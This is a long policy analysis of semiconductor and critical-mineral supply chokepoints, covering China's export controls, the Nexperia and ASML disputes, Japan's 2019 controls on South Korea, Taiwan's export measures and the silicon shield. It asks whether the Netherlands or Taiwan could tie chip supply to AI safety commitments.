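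Both dates could move again. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over a new American rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, which it said violated the leaders' understandings, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in mid-December. Wu Xinbo, a Chinese scholar and former foreign ministry adviser, said that China could accept a short truce because the United States could not end its dependence on Chinese rare earths in two months, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир'я до 2027 року*.

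### How much the controls hurt buyers

The April 2025 licences caused the clearest disruption. Chinese regulations allow officials up to 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide on an application. Magnet exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or closed factories for a time. Sanderson found that magnet exports then recovered so well that the controls barely reduced the year's total, and that British companies had suffered mostly from delays. Exports of heavy rare earth oxides fell, especially to Japan and the United States. China could therefore keep selling profitable finished magnets while making it harder for other countries to produce their own.

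China's ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States did not fully cut off supply. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11,000 kg to about 25,000 kg, even though the ban applied until November. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that some companies had rerouted shipments through third countries. Imports of germanium metal fell by 67%, but imports of germanium dioxide rose by 55%, so the total germanium content fell by only about 25%. Tolcin thinks buyers imported more dioxide to get ahead of possible tariffs on Canada.

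Buyers still paid more. Germanium metal averaged $1,392 a kilogram in Europe in 2023 and about $4,100 in 2025. In mid-2026, European buyers were paying around five times the Chinese price for gallium, dysprosium and terbium, according to the IEA. Such increases can fade. The price of antimony rose from $9.80 a pound in August 2024 to $27.50 in June 2025, then fell to $14.50 a year later as customers used less and new suppliers appeared, according to the investment site Crux Investor.

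The IEA estimates that the October rules, if China fully applied them, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure measures exposure, not expected losses. It counts the full value of products such as cars, even though rare earths make up less than 1% of that value. Many factories would also keep running by using stockpiles or other suppliers.

Governments could protect themselves from a gallium export ban quite cheaply by stockpiling. A year's supply for the United States, about 19,000 kg, would cost $11 million at 2025 import prices, although a sudden large purchase would push the price up. American users held only about nine weeks' supply at the end of 2025. The International Energy Agency estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would have a net cost of less than $900 million a year for all countries outside the dominant supplier. The Congressional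 Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the US government announced Project Vault, a $12 billion mineral reserve, in February 2026.

Replacing Chinese production will take longer. Plants outside China could make about 120,000 kg of gallium a year but produced only around 9,000 kg in 2025, so reopening some of them would more than cover American demand. Rare earths are harder to replace because new mines take about eight years on average, and building a supply chain for magnets would cost around $60 billion over a decade. Rare earth refining became slightly less concentrated in 2025 because of projects in the United States and Malaysia. But the magnet factories planned outside China would have capacity for only a third of the rare earths expected to be mined there by 2035, so China's position in magnets will probably remain strong well into the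 2030s.

### Japan and the 2026 restrictions

Japan's experience is especially relevant because Japan itself has some control over semiconductor supply. In January 2026 China banned exports of all dual-use goods to Japanese military users and for any other use that would strengthen Japan's military. China's spokesman blamed Japanese leaders' remarks about possible armed intervention over Taiwan, according to Shenzhen's commerce bureau (2026). The next day, China opened an anti-dumping investigation into imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to make chips.

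The ban formally applied to military uses, but civilian supplies also seem to have fallen. Japan's dysprosium imports in the first half of 2026 were 82% lower than in the same period of 2024, and no dysprosium arrived in four of the six months. Yttrium imports fell by 74%. These figures are from the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*, cited in Sourceability's *Rare earth supply constraints tighten as new export controls pass* (2026). The April 2025 licences probably explain part of the fall. Even so, China put much more pressure on Japan than on Britain without announcing a general embargo.

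### Nexperia

China has also retaliated against the Netherlands, through the chipmaker Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes some of the simplest chips, diodes and transistors that often cost only a few cents and that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block Nexperia's decisions, because he feared that its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang a week later.

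The dispute also involved Washington. Wingtech had been on a US export blacklist since December 2024, and the new 50% rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia. Court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a different chief executive to get an exemption.

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese factories from exporting finished chips. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but packaged about 70% of its products in China. Other companies sell similar chips, but carmakers have to test a new component before they use it. By late October Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and other manufacturers were warning of shortages.

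China began allowing exemptions in early November, after the Busan meeting, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. He called the suspension a sign of goodwill. But the court kept Zhang suspended, and in February 2026 it ordered a full investigation of Nexperia. The company's Dutch management and its Chinese factories were still in conflict, so supplies did not fully return to normal.

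Retaliation therefore changed what the minister did without undoing everything the Netherlands had achieved. It also showed how China can hurt a holder indirectly. Much of the damage fell on German and Japanese carmakers, whose complaints added to the pressure on The Hague, and the breakthrough came from talks between Trump and Xi. A supply condition would be less provocative than taking powers over a Chinese-owned company, but if it affected China's whole AI industry, it would matter more to Beijing than one maker of cheap chips did.

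### The 2026 decrees against foreign sanctions

China has also increased the legal risk for companies that obey foreign restrictions. Its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against them. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued two more decrees. The first, on supply chains, lets officials investigate and penalise foreign companies that break off normal dealings with Chinese partners. The second lets officials order companies not to comply with foreign laws that China considers improperly extraterritorial. It also lets them blacklist companies that help enforce such laws.

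Suppose the Netherlands let ASML service a Chinese fab only if the fab's AI customers accepted safety inspections. If the fab refused and ASML withdrew its engineers, the fab could complain that ASML had broken off normal dealings, and Chinese officials could then restrict ASML's business in China. The second decree would apply more naturally to the MATCH Act than to a Dutch licence for Dutch machines. But a contract clause that also bound later buyers would look extraterritorial to Beijing, and TSMC and Nvidia would face the same risk if they passed the clause on.

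The decrees' effect depends on how strictly Beijing chooses to enforce them. Chinese chipmakers still need ASML's parts and engineers, so punishing ASML severely would also hurt those chipmakers. Beijing may prefer to threaten punishment so that foreign companies lobby their own governments.

### Safety conditions on China or on both powers

A safety condition aimed only at China would probably fail. The Netherlands could threaten to stop selling and servicing DUV machines, but China already expects further restrictions and has stockpiled machines. Beijing would presumably see the condition as another American attempt to hold back its AI industry, and in 2025 it learned that mineral controls could make Washington back down. A rare earth cut-off that delayed a quarter of ASML's yearly sales would postpone about €11 billion of revenue, more than the company earns from China in a year. ASML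 would recover much of this later, but its other customers would be short of machines in the meantime.

China would not necessarily retaliate. When the Netherlands extended its export licensing to more immersion lithography machines in September 2024, China objected but did not cut off mineral supplies to the Dutch. It may have held back because the Dutch were only taking over controls that the United States already applied. A new Dutch demand for inspections in Chinese data centres would be harder for Beijing to overlook.

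China would be more likely to tolerate a condition that applied equally to it and the United States. It would find such a condition harder to call discriminatory, and might welcome limits on American developers that it could not obtain alone. In September 2026, the two governments were already discussing a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. China might therefore limit its response to protests and slower export licences for minerals, at least if the condition required only reporting.

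Equal wording wouldn't be enough, however, because China cannot buy EUV machines or the best AI chips. If the condition applied only to those goods, China would be making a promise and getting nothing in return. The Netherlands could offer continued servicing of DUV machines in exchange, but only if Washington allowed it.

China would also watch whether the holder enforced the rule against American companies. If a developer in California refused to report but still received chips, Beijing could reasonably treat the rule as a restriction on China alone and retaliate.

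## Past uses of semiconductor supply as pressure

Governments have used chips, or the machines and materials for making them, to put pressure on others several times since 2018. The longest dispute has been over ASML's sales to China. The Netherlands withheld machines from China, but the United States was also putting pressure on the Netherlands, so the case also shows how much bargaining power ASML gives the Dutch with the United States.

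### The blocked EUV sale

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. But a Commerce Department audit found that American parts made up less than 25% of the machine's value, too little for the US to block the sale under its de minimis rule. The officials then tried to persuade the Dutch to stop the sale, holding at least four rounds of talks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019, and the following month Rutte received an American intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired the technology.

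ASML's licence to export an EUV machine to China expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch government didn't renew it. ASML lost one $150 million sale but expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020, because it could still ship older equipment. China lost much more, since it has never received an EUV machine.

The Dutch also had their own security concerns. *Small state influence in high stakes games* (van Veen, 2024), a master's thesis at Leiden University, describes an October 2020 analysis in which the Dutch defence ministry advised against exporting EUV machines to China. The ministry warned that two machines would help China build an independent chip industry and develop AI for uses such as autonomous systems. The analysis suggests that American pressure wasn't the only reason the Netherlands kept refusing, although the ministry also cited the American appeal. It can't explain the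 original decision, because the ministry wrote it more than a year after the licence had expired.

### The 2023 deal and the Dutch controls

Exports of DUV machines were harder for the United States to stop. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had taken the machines off their control list in 2014, so the Netherlands would have to restrict them on its own authority. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. It then needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation because, as CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* explains, companies in those countries could otherwise have replaced some of the American equipment.

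The Dutch had more to lose from restricting DUV machines than from refusing one EUV sale. In *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*, van der Lugt and van der Putten reported that Chinese demand for DUV machines had accounted for 34% of ASML's sales in the first quarter of 2022. They complained that the American rules covered steps in which European firms were strong and left out etching, where American firms led. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November 2022 that Washington couldn't simply impose its changes, because the Americans needed the Dutch too.

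The US, Dutch and Japanese governments reached a deal to limit chip exports to China on 27 January 2023 but did not plan to announce it, according to Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023). When Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher told parliament about the coming controls in March, she didn't mention the United States, Japan or China. CSIS thinks the Dutch and Japanese governments avoided naming China to make retaliation less likely. China's ambassador in The Hague still warned of consequences.

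The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September 2023 and covered ASML's most accurate DUV immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and its successors. But the government also issued licences that let ASML continue some deliveries until January 2024, and Chinese buyers took advantage of the extra time. China's share of ASML's DUV immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a 2026 interview study. The number of machines ASML sold surprised the Dutch government, even though it had issued the licences. A ministry that had trouble tracking deliveries would find it much harder to monitor AI developers' behaviour.

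American officials asked ASML directly to cancel some of the remaining shipments, according to Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*. The Dutch government then partly revoked a licence for two of the restricted models. ASML said in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the revocation affected a small number of Chinese customers and that the company expected no material effect on its 2023 results.

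When the Netherlands took over export licensing for two older DUV machines from Washington in September 2024, ASML (2024) called this a technical change and didn't alter its financial forecasts. ASML could still sell China less accurate machines, so the controls cost the company much less than a complete DUV ban would have. The controls probably hurt China more than ASML, because Chinese chipmakers had to produce advanced chips on older equipment.

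The Netherlands resisted one American demand for longer. In April 2024 the Biden administration was urging it to stop ASML from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese companies already owned, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued that if the company stopped servicing its machines, it wouldn't know where they were or what they were making, as Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls* recounts. The Dutch government kept control of the decision, and ASML was still servicing machines in China in late 2026.

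*Managing dual use technology in an era of great power competition*, a journal case study, treats this as evidence that a smaller country can still make its own decisions. It also attributes the Dutch controls largely to the threat of the foreign direct product rule. Both can be true, because the Dutch could refuse some requests as long as their controls stayed close to what Washington wanted. In April 2025, the Netherlands extended its licensing to more equipment for measuring and inspecting wafers.

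### The interview study of Dutch leverage

Some scholars regard ASML as a powerful bargaining tool. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), for example, wrote that its machines give Europe "great leverage". Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested that belief by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials about the talks on DUV machines. Because ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as a middle power could hope to have, other middle powers would have reason to doubt their own influence if ASML gave the Dutch little.

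The officials explained who had wanted the controls, what had helped the Dutch in the talks, and why the United States hadn't used the foreign direct product rule sooner. Dylan coded their answers by theme. The interviews supported the view that the Netherlands wouldn't have acted when it did without American pressure. Former US officials said the rule had been available from the start, and one compared it to a pistol on the table. They had held back mainly because the Biden administration valued voluntary cooperation with allies. Some also worried that allies would design American parts out of their products. None named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

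The study is a preview of a longer paper and relies on a few weeks of research with a small number of former officials. Former Biden officials may also prefer to remember their restraint as loyalty to allies. The Dutch never publicly threatened to withhold machines from American customers, so the officials had little reason to think about how they would respond, and one found Dutch retaliation hard to imagine. In the earlier calculation, D was very large but p was close to zero, and the interviews can't show what would have happened if p had been higher.

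Some evidence suggests that the Dutch also had influence. The United States restricted its own equipment makers first, at a cost to companies such as Lam Research. Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls, publicly called this a down payment after hearing that allies wanted Washington to have "skin in the game". Accounts of the etching restrictions differ. Dylan presents the October 2022 rules as a response to Dutch complaints about American etching and deposition tools, while van der Lugt writes that Washington restricted etching only after Dutch companies complained that it had been left out. In both accounts, American firms bore more of the cost because the Dutch objected.

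Dylan gives less weight to these concessions, for three reasons. Washington wouldn't have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to hurt Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed in advance on the delay before the Dutch controls took effect, so the delay wasn't a sign of Dutch resistance. And the Dutch withdrew licences for the extra shipments soon after the Americans found out about them. The first reason is weaker than the others, because a government can adopt a policy it believes in and still time it to win over an ally. The continued servicing of Chinese machines is probably the best evidence of Dutch influence, since Washington made a specific request that went unmet for more than two years.

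Interviewees attributed that influence partly to ASML's monopoly and partly to a small group of Dutch officials with strong technical knowledge, close cooperation between the government and ASML, and Rutte's personal attention.

The United States could also use matters unrelated to chips as pressure. In an opinion article, van der Lugt claims without giving a source that it brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations. The claim needs confirmation. If she is right, Washington was prepared to use Europe's security to obtain export controls from an ally, and it would have at least as much reason to do so if the Dutch threatened American companies.

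Dylan concludes that a middle power needs to meet three conditions to have meaningful leverage over a leading power:

1. It controls something that the leading power can't easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand the leading power's retaliation, in the same industry or elsewhere, for long enough.

The Netherlands meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how much it withholds. Dylan mainly considers a general slowdown or halt in EUV deliveries, which would devastate both ASML and its customers. Refusing a few machines to one buyer would cost ASML much less, as the Terafab example showed. The second condition may also be too strict, because a government that cares enough about its aim might accept a larger loss than it imposes. The third condition is the hardest for the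 Dutch to meet, even with a narrow refusal.

### Japan's chemical restrictions on South Korea

In July 2019, Japan acted without American pressure to tighten controls on three materials that South Korean manufacturers needed: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (which goes into flexible screens). Exporters could previously ship these under general licences lasting up to three years. From 4 July they needed a separate licence for each contract, which could take about 90 days. In August, Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners.

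Japan never published a demand that South Korea could meet to end the controls. It attributed them to a breakdown of trust between the two governments and problems with the handling of sensitive goods. But the controls followed South Korean court rulings in late 2018 that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans who had been forced to work for them during the Second World War. Japan maintained that a 1965 treaty had settled those claims, and most observers saw the controls as retaliation.

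South Korea depended heavily on Japan for two of the materials. According to Korean trade data, Japan supplied about 92% of South Korea's photoresist imports and 94% of its fluorinated polyimide imports in the first five months of 2019, but only 44% of its hydrogen fluoride imports. The materials cost little compared with the value of the chips they were used to make. In 2018, South Korea imported about $67 million of Japanese hydrogen fluoride and exported around $127 billion of chips.

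A long interruption could have caused enormous damage, but Japan began approving shipments in August. Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix had to halt production for lack of the materials. Both companies drew on stocks and immediately started testing products from other suppliers. The South Korean government planned to spend 7.8 trillion won (over $6 billion) over seven years on domestic materials, parts and equipment.

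Of the materials Japan restricted, South Korea replaced hydrogen fluoride fastest. Imports from Japan fell to about $36 million in 2019 and $9 million in 2020, 86% less than in 2018. The Korean company Soulbrain expanded its production of high-purity hydrogen fluoride, and SK Materials began making the gas in 2020. Imports recovered only slightly in 2021, even though Japanese companies could again obtain export licences.

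Photoresist was much harder to replace. South Korea bought more from Belgium, but the Japanese company JSR had a joint venture there, so part of the new supply still depended on a Japanese firm. The American company DuPont agreed to produce photoresist for EUV machines in South Korea, and Korean firms began developing their own. Japan still remained by far the largest supplier. Korean manufacturers had replaced the material for which they already had several sources, but had made less progress with photoresist, which gave Japan the most leverage.

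The dispute over the three chemicals also cost Japan money. Its hydrogen fluoride makers permanently lost much of their Korean business. South Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods, and 58% fewer South Koreans visited Japan in September 2019 than a year earlier. South Korea took Japan off its own trusted list, complained to the WTO and announced that it would leave an agreement to share military intelligence. After strong American pressure, it suspended the withdrawal in November 2019, hours before the agreement would have expired.

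The two governments settled in March 2023, after Yoon Suk Yeol had become South Korea's president. Yoon's government said that a Korean foundation, funded by donations from Korean companies, would compensate the victims. Japan then lifted the controls on the three materials, and South Korea withdrew its WTO complaint. Japan restored South Korea's trusted status that July.

Japan therefore got much of what it wanted in the compensation dispute, since the plan didn't require its companies to pay. But the controls probably contributed little to this outcome. They had been in place for almost four years and had become much less effective for hydrogen fluoride. Yoon wanted closer ties with Japan and the United States, partly because of North Korea's weapons programme. A clearer demand might have produced an earlier settlement, although it would also have undermined Japan's claim that the controls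 were ordinary export administration.

### Taiwan's measures in 2025

Taiwan used its export list against China in June 2025 and threatened to withhold chips from South Africa three months later. In June, it added 601 foreign entities to its list of restricted end users, including Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries. Taiwanese companies now need a permit to send these entities strategic high-tech goods.

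The listing probably did little economic harm to either side at first, because American rules had already stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei in September 2020. But it gave Taiwan its own legal basis for investigating cases like one in 2024, when the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made silicon in a Huawei AI processor, apparently ordered through another Chinese company. The listing also covers Taiwanese companies that supply materials or help build factories. China condemned the decision. Taiwan hadn't offered Huawei or SMIC any terms for getting off the list, so it was restricting their access to technology rather than trying to change their behaviour.

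Taiwan's action against South Africa was closer to a supply condition. South Africa has had no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan since 1998 but had let Taiwan keep a representative office in Pretoria. In 2024 South Africa asked Taiwan to move the office to Johannesburg, and in July 2025 it reclassified the office as a commercial one. Taiwan attributed both steps to Chinese pressure.

On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that exporters would need permission to send 47 products, including chips, to South Africa. The rule was due to start after 60 days, but Taiwan suspended it two days after the announcement, saying that South Africa had asked for talks. Because the rule never took effect, it did neither side significant harm.

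South Africa had agreed to talk but hadn't restored the office's status. It had also pointed out that it supplies platinum-group metals, such as palladium, to the chip industry, so even a country with no advanced chip factories could suggest that it had something to withhold in return. Taiwan's quick suspension is consistent with Drezner's argument that threats can achieve more than sanctions already in force. But asking for talks is a small concession, and nobody knows whether South Africa would have made a larger one if Taiwan had waited.

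### What the cases can tell a holder that wants safety commitments

No middle power is known to have withheld chips or chipmaking machines from the United States to change American policy. China has effectively pressured Washington by restricting supply, and Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, argues that its cuts in mineral exports forced the United States to retreat from controls it had called non-negotiable. But China has a far larger economy than the Netherlands or Taiwan and doesn't depend on American protection. The Dutch dispute over Nexperia is not a precedent either, because its target was a Chinese-owned company.

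The lack of cases against the United States is hard to interpret. Middle powers may have feared retaliation, or they may have had no demand important enough to justify the risk. The interview study offers some support for the first explanation, since one official said that using ASML as a weapon would take more willingness to accept risk than the Dutch had shown. But the Netherlands and the United States disagreed only about how far to restrict China. A serious AI accident might give a Dutch government a much stronger reason to take the risk.

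None of these governments was trying to make AI development safer, either. The Dutch defence ministry came closest when it warned about China's use of AI in autonomous systems, but its answer was to deny China the machines regardless of any safety promises China might make. The cases also differ in whether the target had a way to regain supply.

| Case | Could the target regain supply by complying? | Did the target change its policy? |
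|---|---|---|
| Dutch refusal of EUV machines to China | No | No |
| Dutch controls on DUV machines | No | No |
| Japanese controls on South Korea | Unclear, because Japan stated no terms | Yes, but mostly for other reasons |
| Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC | No | No |
| Taiwan's threat to South Africa | Yes | It agreed only to talks |

China's refusal to change course in three of the five cases is weak evidence of whether a safety condition could work, because the Netherlands and Taiwan weren't offering it a bargain. The other two cases are more relevant. Both involved a target that couldn't easily harm the holder as much as the United States could, and a cut-off of chip supplies didn't quickly change policy in either case. They do show that a government can introduce new licence requirements within days or weeks, and that buyers may start looking for substitutes as soon as the government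 announces them, even if the goods keep arriving.

The United States set a better precedent for imposing conditions on a company's conduct in April 2018, when it banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken an earlier settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and announced within a month that it had stopped its main operations. In June it agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its leadership and accept for ten years a compliance team chosen by the US government. The United States lifted the ban in July.

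ZTE accepted inspectors inside the company in return for renewed supply, much as an AI developer could be required to admit safety auditors in return for chips. The cut-off worked quickly because ZTE, unlike an AI developer with working data centres, needed new chips for every product it sold. The US government also had much less reason to fear retaliation than the Dutch or Taiwanese governments would, although President Trump softened the punishment after Xi Jinping asked for help.

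## The silicon shield and the cost to Taiwan of threatening its protector

Taiwan has more to fear from an American reaction than the Netherlands does. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and hopes for its help in a war. Many Taiwanese believe their chip industry makes an attack less likely and American help more likely. The journalist Craig Addison called this protection the "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. If he was right, a threat to withhold chips over AI safety could make Taiwan less secure.

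The term "silicon shield" covers two claims that people often treat as one. Pottinger's *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* gives the version popular in Taiwan, that China won't attack because damage to Taiwan's fabs would hurt China's economy as much as anyone's. This is true only if China's leaders need the chips, expect a war to cut them off, and care about that more than about controlling Taiwan. A footnote mentions the other version, that the world's powers couldn't let China attack such an important supplier. That is true only if the United States needs the chips enough to risk war with a nuclear power and can't get them more safely by building fabs at home.

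### Whether China's need for chips deters an attack

A war over Taiwan would be expensive for China. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated how far output would fall in the first year of a war or a blockade.

| | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12% |
| China | 17% | 9% |
| United States | 7% | 3% |
| World | 10% | 5% |

The estimates of this loss include sanctions, lost trade and financial panic as well as missing chips, so a war would hurt China badly even if Taiwan made no chips. China still buys many Taiwanese chips, but it has less to lose at TSMC than it once did because American rules already stop TSMC from making the best AI processors for Chinese companies.

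Chinese statements give little sign that chips deter Beijing from attacking Taiwan. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 sets out when China would use force, and its conditions concern Taiwan's political status, not the economy. Some nationalists see the fabs as a prize. Pottinger cites a commentator who claimed in 2021 that China could nationalise TSMC immediately after taking the island. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-linked think tank, said China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Neither statement was an announcement of government policy.

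Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, thinks the nationalists are wrong about the fabs, because even an undamaged fab would need its Taiwanese workers and daily support from American and Japanese companies. But he doubts that Beijing fears the silicon shield, and expects chips to be at most a secondary factor in a decision to invade. China refrained from invading for almost four decades before TSMC existed, so the lack of an invasion since then is weak evidence that chips prevented one.

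### The silicon testudo

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers protects Taiwan, and that the usual account of the shield gets this mechanism wrong. If TSMC could make advanced chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, its fabs would give China a reason to invade. Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War because a conqueror can pump oil, but an invader couldn't run TSMC's fabs without Dutch machines, German optics and lasers, American design software and Japanese chemicals. Pham and Scholten call these combined chokepoints the "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields.

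Pham and Scholten argue convincingly about what China would gain from the fabs, but they don't show that China would give up an invasion it wanted for political reasons. They say their research finds that trade in goods without substitutes deters military conflict, but few past conflicts involved goods closely comparable to EUV machines. They also accept that the deterrent works better against a full-scale invasion than against a blockade or other pressure.

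According to unconfirmed reports, ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines remotely after an invasion. A remote shut-off would deter China only if its leaders believed in it. It might also add little, because an occupier would lose access to ASML's parts and engineers anyway. And if ASML controls the switch, it gives the Netherlands more leverage than it gives Taiwan.

Pham and Scholten think the United States is weakening the testudo in two ways. Its export controls encourage China to replace foreign suppliers, and its subsidies for domestic fabs reduce its stake in Taiwan. They would prefer narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. Like a supply condition, these would give China a way to regain supply. They concede that their advice assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expects a war soon might reasonably prefer to slow China's chipmaking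 now.

### Whether the United States would fight for Taiwan's chips

The United States had reasons to protect Taiwan before it needed Taiwan's chips. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which is older than TSMC, requires the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons and to maintain its own capacity to resist an attack on the island, but does not require it to fight. In 1996, when American companies depended far less on TSMC than they do now, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan after China fired missiles into nearby waters.

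Chips have made Taiwan more important since then, but the United States would still suffer heavy losses in a war. In 2023 CSIS published the results of 24 runs of a war game about a Chinese invasion in 2026. Taiwan remained self-governing in most of them, but the United States usually lost two aircraft carriers and thousands of troops. China's decision to invade was a premise of every game, and American intervention was a premise of nearly all of them, so they didn't test either version of the silicon shield.

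Surveys don't support the second version much either. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in 2021 that 52% of Americans favoured sending troops if China invaded Taiwan. The share was lower in the following years, even as the world's dependence on TSMC became much better known.

Depending on Taiwan's chips can also make Americans want to end that dependence. In 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, said he would defend Taiwan until the United States no longer needed its chips, a goal he hoped to reach by 2028. trend's *TSMC investiert 100 Milliarden Dollar in den USA* reports that President Trump has accused Taiwan of taking business from American chipmakers, which the Taiwanese government denies. Goldstein (2026) warns Americans against letting the shield trap them in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*.

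### TSMC's move to Arizona

When TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, it planned to invest $12 billion. It now plans to spend $265 billion on ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The Standard's *TSMC chief announces $100 billion US investment* (2026) reports that Trump gave the total as $365 billion at a ceremony on 4 December 2026, but that TSMC later confirmed the lower figure. The extra $100 billion announced at the ceremony was the same sum TSMC had already promised in July.

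| Arizona fab | Process | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Producing since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Installing equipment, production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm | Under construction, production planned for 2028–2029 |
| Fourth | Not stated | Construction began in March 2026 |
| Fifth | Not stated | Construction has just begun |

TSMC is also building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, chief executive C.C. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Over 90% of its capacity and 87% of its employees are in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success*. TSMC's forecast that Arizona will have about 30% of its most advanced capacity predates the latest $100 billion, so the eventual share could be higher. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, still thinks American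 production is unlikely to match Taiwan's, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

In September 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick aimed to raise the American share of world chip output from 2% to 40%, TrendForce reported. At the December 2026 ceremony, he said American fabs would meet 40% and then 50% of American demand for cutting-edge chips, up from less than 2%, according to Mint's *'No more wafers'*. Meeting half of American demand is a much easier target than making 40% of the world's chips.

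The trade terms that the United States and Taiwan agreed in January 2026 reward companies for moving chip production to the United States. The United States promised to cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in the United States, and the Taiwanese government was to guarantee another $250 billion in credit. A chipmaker building an American fab can import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of the separate chip tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity afterwards. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move, but Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible.

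### Taiwan's rule on its newest processes

Taiwan tries to keep its lead by limiting which processes TSMC can use abroad, though the government has changed its position several times. In early 2025, then economy minister J.W. Kuo said TSMC could decide whether to make 2-nanometre chips in the United States, according to Bamboo Works' *Taiwan lifts advanced chip manufacturing export restrictions for U.S*. That April, Taiwan's parliament amended Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Act to require approval for more foreign investments, according to Law.asia. Premier Cho Jung-tai linked the change to an "N minus 1" rule, heise online's *Now official* reports. Under this rule, TSMC's foreign fabs must stay at least one generation behind its newest process in Taiwan.

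Officials have since described a stricter "N minus 2" rule, requiring a gap of two generations. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* presented it as a proposal, but Taiwan News reported that a deputy science minister told parliament it was already policy. The table uses TSMC's main generations and its plan to start volume production of its A14 process in 2028.

| Newest process in Taiwan | Newest allowed abroad under N minus 1 | Newest allowed abroad under N minus 2 |
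|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 3 nm | 5 nm, including the 4 nm version |
| A14 | 2 nm | 3 nm |

A strict N minus 2 rule would delay TSMC's Arizona plans by blocking 3-nanometre production there in 2027 and 2-nanometre production in 2028–2029, unless officials counted intermediate versions as full generations. But the cabinet said in July 2026 that it respected TSMC's expansion abroad, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026), so officials may apply the rule loosely.

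Even a strict rule wouldn't keep all AI processors in Taiwan, since TSMC already runs the process used for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona. Taiwan could therefore stay ahead in manufacturing while losing part of its control over AI chips. For now, TSMC still sends Arizona-made chips to Taiwan for advanced packaging, but in June 2026 it signed a ten-year deal with the packaging company Amkor to expand advanced packaging in the United States.

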